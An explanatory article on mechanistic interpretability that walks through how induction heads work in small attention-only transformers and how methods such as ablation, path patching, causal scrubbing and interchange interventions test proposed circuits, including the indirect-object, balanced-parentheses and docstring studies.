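# How a Three-Layer Attention-Only Transformer Solves a Task in Stages, and What Layer-by-Layer Circuit Analysis Can Establish

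## Attention-only transformers and the two-layer induction head (2021–2022)

An attention-only transformer is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence using only attention layers. It is a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A standard transformer alternates attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, with feed-forward layers (often called MLPs, short for multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. Researchers sometimes leave out the feed-forward layers to make the network easier to study. A model with two or three attention layers predicts text poorly, but it is small enough that researchers can try to work out what every layer computes.

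Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, and it usually explains them in terms of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that contributes to some behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The best-known example is the induction head, which needs two attention layers and continues patterns that a text has begun to repeat. A three-layer circuit that researchers described in 2025 goes further and infers from the context which earlier token the next one depends on. Both explanations assign one step of a computation to each layer. Proposing such an explanation is fairly easy, but judging the evidence for it is harder.

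Most of the vocabulary comes from two papers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed models with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a model's in-context learning could be explained by the first paper's main finding, the induction head.

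### Tokens, the residual stream and one attention head

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

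Between the embedding and the unembedding, every position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so in an attention-only model the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention heads. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. Each head uses only a small share of the stream's dimensions (64 out of 768 in a typical model of Elhage and colleagues), so heads can store different pieces of information without disturbing one another.

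An attention head moves information between positions. From the residual vector $x_i$ at each position $i$, it computes three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, scores how much $i$ should draw on $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

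A head of dimension 4 at the third of four positions might have query $q_3 = (2,0,1,0)$ and keys $k_1 = (2,1,0,0)$, $k_2 = (0,3,0,1)$ and $k_3 = (1,0,0,2)$. The dot products are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the first entries of the three value vectors are 10, 0 and 20, the first entry of the weighted average is about 11.5. Scores ten times as large would put more than 99.99 per cent of the attention on the first position. A head with large enough parameters can therefore act almost like a lookup of a single item, and the circuits below depend on this.

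The causal mask excludes the fourth position by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, a fourth key of $(5,0,0,0)$ would score 5 and receive 93 per cent of the weight. In training, a model predicts the next token at all positions at once, so an unmasked head could copy the answer from the next position.

Of the components described so far, only the mask depends on word order, so models also need positional information. A common method adds a position vector to each token's embedding at the start. Elhage and colleagues instead add sinusoidal position vectors only when computing queries and keys. Shifting by one position rotates such a vector, so a head can attend to the previous token, for example, by building that rotation into its weights. The position itself never enters the residual stream, and this determines which of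 two induction circuits these models can have.

### Where to look and what to copy

A feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function prevents anyone from multiplying the matrices together and reading off the combined effect. Attention has a nonlinearity too, the softmax, but it acts only on the weights of the average. Suppose one runs the model, records all its attention maps, and runs it again with those maps held fixed. In an attention-only model everything that remains is matrix multiplication, and the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. (This treats layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the real models contain, as a constant factor.)

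Attention-only transformers leave out feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness of their work. They left the layers out partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

What they gained was a clean split of each head into two parts. Written in one line, a head's attention weights and its output at position $i$ are

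$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only as the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. One can study the two circuits separately.

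For a whole model the same trick gives a sum over paths. With no layers at all, the logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, and the best such a model can do is store which token tends to follow which (bigram statistics). With one layer, and with $x_j$ now standing for the embedding of token $j$, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U x_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV}\, x_j .$$

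Each term is a route from an input token to the output. The first follows the residual stream directly, and each of the others passes through one head. Multiplying the matrices with the OV circuit between $W_U$ and $W_E$ gives a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. Placing the QK circuit between two copies of $W_E$ gives another table of the same size. Together, the tables show what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules such as raising the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" occurs earlier.

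The tables also predict a specific kind of mistake. One table links "keep" with the current tokens "in" and "at", the other links "keep" with the outputs "mind" and "bay", and neither ties a particular current token to a particular output. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must therefore also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Errors of this type were common in the trained weights. It is less clear whether the tables let anyone understand the model, since one expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. The paper compares a one-layer model to a large database, because its algorithm is not mysterious but it contains too much for a person to remember.

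Path decomposition is easy to follow in smaller models. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on six-token sequences containing one name twice and another once, where the right answer was the name that appeared once. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads was always right. Adhikari split the two-head model's final vector into the parts each head wrote. One head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's lay closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name. The split was imperfect because the subtracting head also wrote a little along the sum.

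### Three ways for a later head to use an earlier one

A second layer adds more paths. With twelve heads per layer there are 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer, 169 in all. If that were the whole story, a second layer would mostly mean more skip-trigrams. The larger change is in the attention weights. A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the first layer's output, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways:

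- **Q-composition:** the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and so changes what the current position searches for.
- **K-composition:** the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys, and so changes which searches an earlier position answers to.
- **V-composition:** the earlier head's output enters the later head's values, and so changes what information travels.

V-composition creates what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention map is the matrix product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and its OV circuit is $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. Two heads that each fetch from one position back would together fetch from two back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a new head in this way, because they act inside the softmax. Their effect can be seen by expanding the later head's attention score. Let $x^1_i$ be the stream after the first layer, which is the embedding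 $x_i$ plus the first-layer heads' outputs. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is, up to scaling, $(x^1_i)^\top W_{QK}\, x^1_j$. It expands into four kinds of term: embeddings on both sides, an earlier head's output on the key side only (K-composition), an earlier head's output on the query side only (Q-composition), and earlier heads' outputs on both sides.

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, most heads were not involved in any substantial composition. They compared the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the separate matrices, and found K-composition between one first-layer head and a handful of second-layer heads. They later found a bug in the code for the one diagram showing these results. The corrected diagram keeps that connection but shows a somewhat messier circuit than the textbook version, with additional connections,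 notably two second-layer heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens.

### The induction head on the sequence A B C A

These second-layer heads are induction heads. Given a sequence such as A B C A, an induction head raises the probability of B, because B followed A earlier in the sequence. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occur together in ordinary text, so a stored table of likely pairs cannot explain the behavior.

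A single ordinary layer cannot do this. To find B, the head at the final A must give position 2 a high score because of the token *before* position 2, but a first-layer head's score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions. Sanford and colleagues later supplied a proof of this limitation, which *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) cites. In the two-layer solution, the first layer stores at each position which token came before it, and the second layer uses that information to find B.

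In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into an unused part of the residual stream. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token and its keys from these copied identities. If the current token is A and the sequence earlier contained A followed by B, the head attends most strongly to B's position, because the identity copied there is A. The head's OV circuit then copies B to the output.

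The models of Elhage and colleagues place a special start token before every text, and it is worth including here. Without it, the first A would have nothing to attend to but itself, would record A as its own predecessor, and would produce a false match. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else 0:

| Position | Token | Record after layer 1 | Score against current token A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
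| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 (current) | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

In trained models, the start token also gives the induction head a position to attend to when nothing in the context matches, in which case the head writes almost nothing.

The induction head depends on the K-composition term $x_i^\top W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$, where "ind" and "prev" mark the induction head and the previous-token head. Through this term, the induction head scores position $j$ by the token at position $j-1$. For the circuit to work, the product of the two matrices must give high values when the tokens at positions $i$ and $j-1$ are the same, and the induction head's OV circuit must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

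*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares this mechanism with a second one that produces the same behaviour. In the second, a first-layer head at the final A attends to the earlier A and copies its *position*, here 1. The second-layer head uses that position in its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to position 2. This is Q-composition, and Olsson and colleagues report signs of it in GPT-2. Their own models cannot use it because position never enters the residual stream. In both circuits, a second-layer head at the final A attends to B, so distinguishing them requires examining the first layer or the weights that connect the two layers, not just that head's attention map.

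### What the weights showed

Elhage and colleagues observed that attention maps in general can be informative without showing how heads work together. The induction head's map often explains a prediction by showing where the head attended. But it doesn't show that the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends, and someone who examined the two maps separately would miss the previous-token head's role.

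"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore draws its evidence mostly from the weights. It summarises a matrix by its eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line. A positive eigenvalue in an expanded OV circuit means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying means. For each head, the paper divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, once for the OV circuit and once for the K-composition term. Both ratios were strongly positive for all the induction heads. These heads were chosen for their large K-composition terms, but the paper argues that this doesn't make the result circular, because a large term need not be positive and nothing in the selection favoured positive OV circuits. It also acknowledges that the statistic is imperfect, since a matrix with only positive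 eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

They also tested the heads' behaviour on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are no help, and the heads attended where predicted. An ablation (removing part of the computation to see what the model loses) indicated that the virtual heads of V-composition contributed little. So for this one small model, the mechanism found in the weights matched the attention pattern on a hard test case. It was still unclear how much of the model's overall performance came from that mechanism.

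### What Olsson and colleagues tested

For larger models, where reading the weights is impractical, Olsson and colleagues switched to a definition by behaviour. An induction head is any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The test has lasted. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) still scores heads by running a model on 1,000 tokens repeated once and averaging the attention from each token in the second copy to the successor of its twin in the first:

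$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{999}\sum_{m=1}^{999} A_{1000+m,\; m+1} .$$

Here $A$ is the head's attention map and $m$ counts positions within a copy. The formula covers only the prefix-matching half of the definition and does not distinguish between the two circuits described above.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, by which they meant that models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They computed this difference for 34 models at many points during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times.

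In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly and early in training. For the larger models, the change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before the change, the gap between the loss early in the text and the loss late in the text was under 0.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Afterwards it stayed at about 0.4 nats, which means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

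The coincidence is striking across so many models, but it is a correlation, and the paper acknowledges an obvious confound. This may be when a model first becomes able to combine layers, so that induction heads and several other mechanisms arise together. For the large models, there were also only about 15 snapshots of the whole training run, which makes a coincidence in time less surprising.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, later tracked a two-layer attention-only model of about 3 million parameters through training. It learned bigram statistics, then common longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads and finally induction heads. In-context learning improved as the induction heads formed. The heads would be expected to form in this order if the induction head depends on the previous-token head, but the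 order of appearance is again only a correlation.

**The altered architecture.** If one-layer models fail because a key cannot carry information about the preceding token, then supplying that information should cure them. Olsson and colleagues built models with a "smeared key", in which each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$ that blends the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

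$$k^h_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The blended key at B now contains some of A. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than their unaltered controls. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* later pursued the same idea, a small adjustment to attention that lets a single layer do the job.

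This intervention is stronger evidence than the timing because the experimenters changed something and the predicted effect followed. But they changed the architecture, and smeared keys help any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The authors conclude only that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that a large model may well have other mechanisms.

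The strongest evidence came from removing heads one at a time from trained models of one to six layers. In the attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal raised the in-context learning score. The score is a difference that measures how much context improves prediction, so a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

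The main ablation results come from running the model twice. The first run saved all attention maps. The second set one head's output to zero and forced every map to its saved state, so later heads attended to the same positions as before. This procedure measures what a head contributes through its output but not how it affects where other heads attend, which is the previous-token head's entire job in the induction circuit. The ablations are therefore causal evidence that the output of induction heads matters, but they provide little evidence about the connection between the two layers, for which the main evidence is still the analysis of the weights.

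*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ran a complementary test on a labelling task, holding the second layer's attention patterns and values fixed while removing the first-layer heads' direct route to the output. Accuracy fell only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so the first layer contributes to this task through the second. In a comment published beside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, which had found the same circuit in its own two-layer models, reported replacing each head's attention with the idealised pattern that the theory predicts. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost when the previous-token head is removed. For the induction head, a rule that attends to exact matches, and to the first token by default, recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row (A B C … A B, then C) recovered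 another 10.

These are perhaps the most useful numbers of the period because they measure the gap between the simple description and the trained head. The first-layer part of the description is almost exactly right, but about a quarter of what the induction head does falls outside the stated rules.

For large models the case was weaker throughout. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on them. They did show individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that pass the induction test on random tokens and also do more abstract matching. One of them attends to the corresponding word when a sentence reappears in another language. Another, on lines of text that follow one of four templates, puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right template. Such cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few striking heads cannot show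 what share of in-context learning they supply. The authors graded their own evidence for the claim that induction heads supply *most* of it:

| Line of evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
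| Ablation of heads | strong, causal | medium, causal | none |
| Heads that match abstract patterns | none | none | plausibility only |
| Mechanism read from the weights | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Similar curves at all sizes | none | none | analogy only |

The grades look fair, but "Strong, causal" in the first column applies only to the importance of the heads. A reader could easily think it also applies to the two-step mechanism.

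### A fixed rule for where to look

Training fixes the rules that both heads follow, and the context determines only which tokens the induction head finds. In every text, the previous-token head attends one position back and records the token there. The induction head uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter" for the first time. Models got *worse* at predicting that "Potter" during the abrupt change, because they had learned a rule that led them to predict "Dursley".

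A harder case is a family of sequences in which a single earlier token determines each next token, but the distance back to that earlier token, called the lag, varies between sequences. In one sequence, the current token determines the next; in another, the token two places before the current one does. A head with a built-in offset that works for the first sequence will attend to the wrong token in the second. To predict both well, a model has to check each candidate lag against the tokens it has already seen, add up the results over the whole context, and then use the totals to direct its attention. The two-layer induction head has no stage that could add up these results.

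## Tests that change a model's internals to check a circuit (2022–2023)

Olsson and colleagues' ablations left the connection between the induction circuit's two layers largely untested. In 2022 and 2023, researchers developed tests that could check such connections. In these tests, the experimenter runs a model, overwrites some of its internal values, and compares the new output with the output expected if the proposed circuit is correct.

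The sequence A B C A, preceded by a start token, can serve as an example for all of these tests. The hypothesis is the K-composition circuit, in which the previous-token head records at B that the token before it was A, and the induction head uses that record to find B. The main rival is the Q-composition circuit, in which the final A receives the earlier A's position instead.

### Removing a head

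Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Ablating the previous-token head destroys the prediction of B if the hypothesis is true, but does little if the rival hypothesis is. A worse prediction shows that something downstream depends on the head's output, but not which connection carries it. The output might reach the induction head's keys, queries or values, or go straight to the logits.

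The results depend heavily on what replaces a head's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They used the average instead, which keeps only what the averaged inputs have in common, so the choice of inputs matters. Their task used sentences that repeat a name, and averaging over these would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, so they averaged over sentences with three different names.

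Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another random input. People who think a component is irrelevant to a task usually mean that its output carries no information the task needs, and rarely that the output could be any number at all. A resampled value is typical of the component but unrelated to the current input, whereas zero or an average may be a value the component never produces.

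Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, showed that the choice of replacement can change the result. They gave GPT-2 small the words "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen, which usually leads the model to produce another number. When they added random noise to the number's representation and passed the result through one of two heads, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1 per cent to 82.5 or 83.9 per cent, depending on the head. When they instead used the head's output for a different number, the probability stayed at about 88 per cent. These heads probably help the model recognise that there is a number before the hyphen, whatever its value. Noise destroys this information as well as the number's value, and it may also produce internal values that don't normally occur in the model.

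### Swapping values between two runs

Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one respect, here A B C A and D B C A. In the second, the final A has not appeared earlier, so there is no continuation to copy. The experimenter takes the previous-token head's output at B's position from the second run and inserts it into the first. That position now records D as the previous token instead of A, so the induction head should lose its match and B's logit should fall. The reverse patch should make the model predict B in the second sequence, even though D precedes B there. Under the rival mechanism, neither patch has much effect, because the relevant information travels through the final position.

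Running the patch in both directions matters when several heads contribute to a behaviour. If the behaviour needs two heads together, disrupting either one in the intact run damages it, but restoring only one in the altered run does not bring it back. If either head is enough alone, disrupting one has no effect, while restoring one brings the behaviour back.

A patched head still sends its new output to every later component. Path patching changes what one receiver gets and leaves the rest alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it for connections between heads, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes through a network. They write the network out with a separate copy of the input for every route. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ with a residual stream, this gives

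$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3)+x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

With the same input in all four places, this is the original network. To test whether the second layer ignores the first, one puts an unrelated input $x_c$ in place of $x_3$ and leaves the original input $x_r$ everywhere else. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. In general, every route that the hypothesis treats as unimportant receives $x_c$. If $G_H$ is the network after these replacements and $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

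$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\,\delta\bigl(G(x_r),\,G(x_c)\bigr)} .$$

On the sequence A B C A, patching the route from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys should destroy the prediction of B, but patching the previous-token head's routes to the induction head's queries or values, or directly to the logits, should not.

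Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using 100,000 passages of web text. They defined a score of zero as the model's error when the two induction heads were fed unrelated text. The claim that the values come only from the attended token scored 64.1 per cent, the matching claim for queries scored 48.7 per cent, and the claim that the keys come only from the previous-token head scored 53.3 per cent. All three claims together scored 28.2 per cent.

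They then added routes to see what was missing. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so deliver a second, transformed copy of the current token. Including this copy raised the score to 48.6 per cent. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2 per cent. Many of the remaining errors were on words, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the text. One of the two heads apparently also promotes earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding routes for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5 per cent. So the textbook circuit is present in the model, but it leaves out most of what these two heads contribute.

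### Testing every claim at once

A path-patching hypothesis covers only where information flows, while causal scrubbing also tests what the information is. The researcher matches parts of the network with steps of a simpler computation. Working backwards from the output, the procedure picks a random input for each matched part on which the corresponding step has the same result, and substitutes the part's value from that input. Unmatched parts get values from any random input. The procedure makes all these substitutions in the same run and measures how well the network still performs.

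In the test case, the previous-token head's output at B's position can be replaced with its output from any text that has A just before that position, and the copied value can be replaced with one from any text that has B there. If the hypothesis is true, the model still predicts B. If the induction head also relies on the token two places back, the substitutions scramble that token and performance falls.

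*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a simplified version of this test on what appears to be the same two-layer model, using tokens after which induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are the share of that gap each hypothesis recovered.

| What the induction heads may use | Values | Queries | Keys | All at once |
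|---|---|---|---|---|
| The textbook circuit | 90 | 51 | 79 | 35 |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous token | 97 | 76 | 86 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 97 | 87 | 91 | 76 |
| Also the effect, for queries, of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 97 | 91 | 86 |

When the team described the experiment to some of the induction-heads researchers, they guessed roughly how low the first score would be. The scores are higher than those from path patching partly because the two studies measure error differently. This one compares average losses, so an improvement on one token can cancel a deterioration on another. In the path-patching study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues summed the absolute change on each token, which prevents this cancellation.

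### Matching a network to an algorithm

For each position, the induction algorithm has an explicit variable holding the preceding token. In an interchange intervention, researchers change one of these variables in the algorithm and the corresponding values in the network, then check whether both give the same new answer.

Suppose the base input is A B C A and the source is D A E F. In the source, D precedes the second token and A precedes the third. If these two records are moved into the base, the algorithm treats C as the token that followed A, so its answer changes from B to C. If the previous-token head's outputs represent this variable, moving them from the source run to the base run should make the network predict C as well. Under the rival mechanism, it still predicts B. Predicting a specific new answer is a stricter test than predicting damage, because many kinds of interference would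 lower B's probability but few would raise C's.

The theory behind these tests, causal abstraction, defines when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability that covers activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing changes activations that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same, whereas interchange interventions change ones that should matter and compare the result with the algorithm's own output. Interchange interventions also require researchers to guess which parts of the network match which of the algorithm's variables, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a wrong guess can miss a structure that exists.

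### Necessary, sufficient and complete

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour when researchers replace all activations outside it with those from a corrupted input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

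A circuit must also be complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task. Suppose five identical heads decide an output by majority vote. Any three of them are enough to determine the output, so a three-head circuit passes a sufficiency test even though it omits two heads that do the same work. Removing any one head doesn't change the output either, so ablating the heads one at a time could make each look unnecessary.

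### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a three-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers, that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was 99.99 per cent accurate on random strings. The team thought two heads checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis and had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A third head, reading from right to left, checked that the nesting depth never went negative.

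The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of performance when it included a detailed account of how the model computed the first check, 84 per cent with a detailed account of the second, and 72 per cent with both. An early version that left out the opening symbol had also scored 88 per cent, and adding the symbol raised the score to 93. Researchers couldn't tell from the early score that a feature was missing, because random strings that pass one version of the check usually pass the other. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

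The percentage scale also makes the result look better than it is. Zero per cent was set at the loss after shuffling the labels, which was 4.30 because the model is confident and confident wrong answers produce a very high loss. The full hypothesis scored 72 per cent, with a loss of 1.22. A constant guess that gave "balanced" its base rate of 26 per cent for every string would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model therefore did worse than a constant guess, although it may still contain useful information behind its overconfidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using such a guess as the zero point when a model is very confident.

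### Argument names in Python docstrings

Python programmers often describe a function's arguments in a docstring below its first line, in the order they appear in the definition. If a function takes `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has covered the first two, the next name should be `files`. A four-layer attention-only transformer predicted the right name about 75 per cent of the time. When researchers added extra names to the definition so that counting lines would no longer work, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, still above the 17 per cent expected by chance.

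They used activation patching on 50 prompts at a time, replacing either the answer or the names before it with random words. In the function definition, two heads carry `size` forward, via the comma, to the position of `files`. In the docstring, an induction head carries `size` from the last completed line to the current position. Two heads in the final layer match the `size` information at these two positions and copy `files`. The circuit therefore has three levels of composition, because other heads prepare both sides of the match. One second-layer head works in both the definition and the docstring, as a rough previous-token head after a comma and as an induction head after `param`, so neither label alone describes it.

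As a final check, the investigators resampled every head outside an eight-head circuit, and accuracy was 42 per cent. Adding three heads to the circuit raised accuracy to 58 per cent, slightly above the full model's. But removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 per cent, so some heads were lowering it. A partial circuit can therefore match the full model's accuracy even when it leaves out useful heads, because it also leaves out harmful ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later ran statistical tests on six published circuits and found that this one passed the test for superfluous parts. For two of the six, removing 20 per cent of the connections made little difference.

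### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

Wang and colleagues studied a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. These include induction heads, which here supply a position instead of a next word. A second group carries this signal to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the "name mover" heads and reduces their attention to both Johns. The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it.

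To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues took the average difference between the two names' logits, written $F$. The full model $M$ scored 3.56 and the circuit $C$ came within 0.46, or 87 per cent. This measure of faithfulness is again a difference of averages. A smaller circuit, which they built for comparison, came within 0.1. For completeness they removed the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and asked whether

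$$\bigl|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\bigr|$$

stayed small. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads, where the smaller circuit failed. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score, so the 26 heads leave out something important.

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. Only four of the eight strongest replacements had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages robustness. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, describes the same kind of compensation between layers, where a later layer appears to take over the function of an ablated attention layer. A small drop after ablation is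 therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

Path patching straight to the logits measures a head's direct contribution, without the changes its absence would cause in later heads. Removing whole classes of heads, or searching for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, can reveal duplicates. For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research proposes an adversary who makes the hypothesis more specific wherever this changes the result most. For example, the adversary might point out heads that suppress a heuristic, since leaving them out can make an incomplete explanation score too well.

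A circuit can also suggest where a model will fail. Because this one depends on detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

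Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the indirect-object study and causal scrubbing, later wrote in a comment on the causal scrubbing post that very faithful explanations of models beyond toy size were probably infeasible, and that researchers should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. A commenter pointed out in reply that an explanation of modular arithmetic in toy networks had held up quite well.

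### The same task in a minimal model

In October 2025 Adhikari studied the indirect-object task in models trained on nothing else. A one-layer model with two heads solves the task with a much simpler circuit than GPT-2 small's. It has no backup head, and its two heads work in parallel, with neither passing a position to the other and their outputs combined only in the final sum. When Adhikari gave all names the same averaged embedding, the first head's attention barely changed, so it finds the names by position. A model trained without positional information reached only about 70 per cent accuracy.

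Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each and removed the first layer's output separately from the second head's queries, values and keys. Accuracy fell by about 100, 93 and 27 per cent respectively. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to interactions between queries and keys, but these results suggest queries and values. The results need some caution because accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, which suggests that the ablation misdirected the second head as well as depriving it of information.

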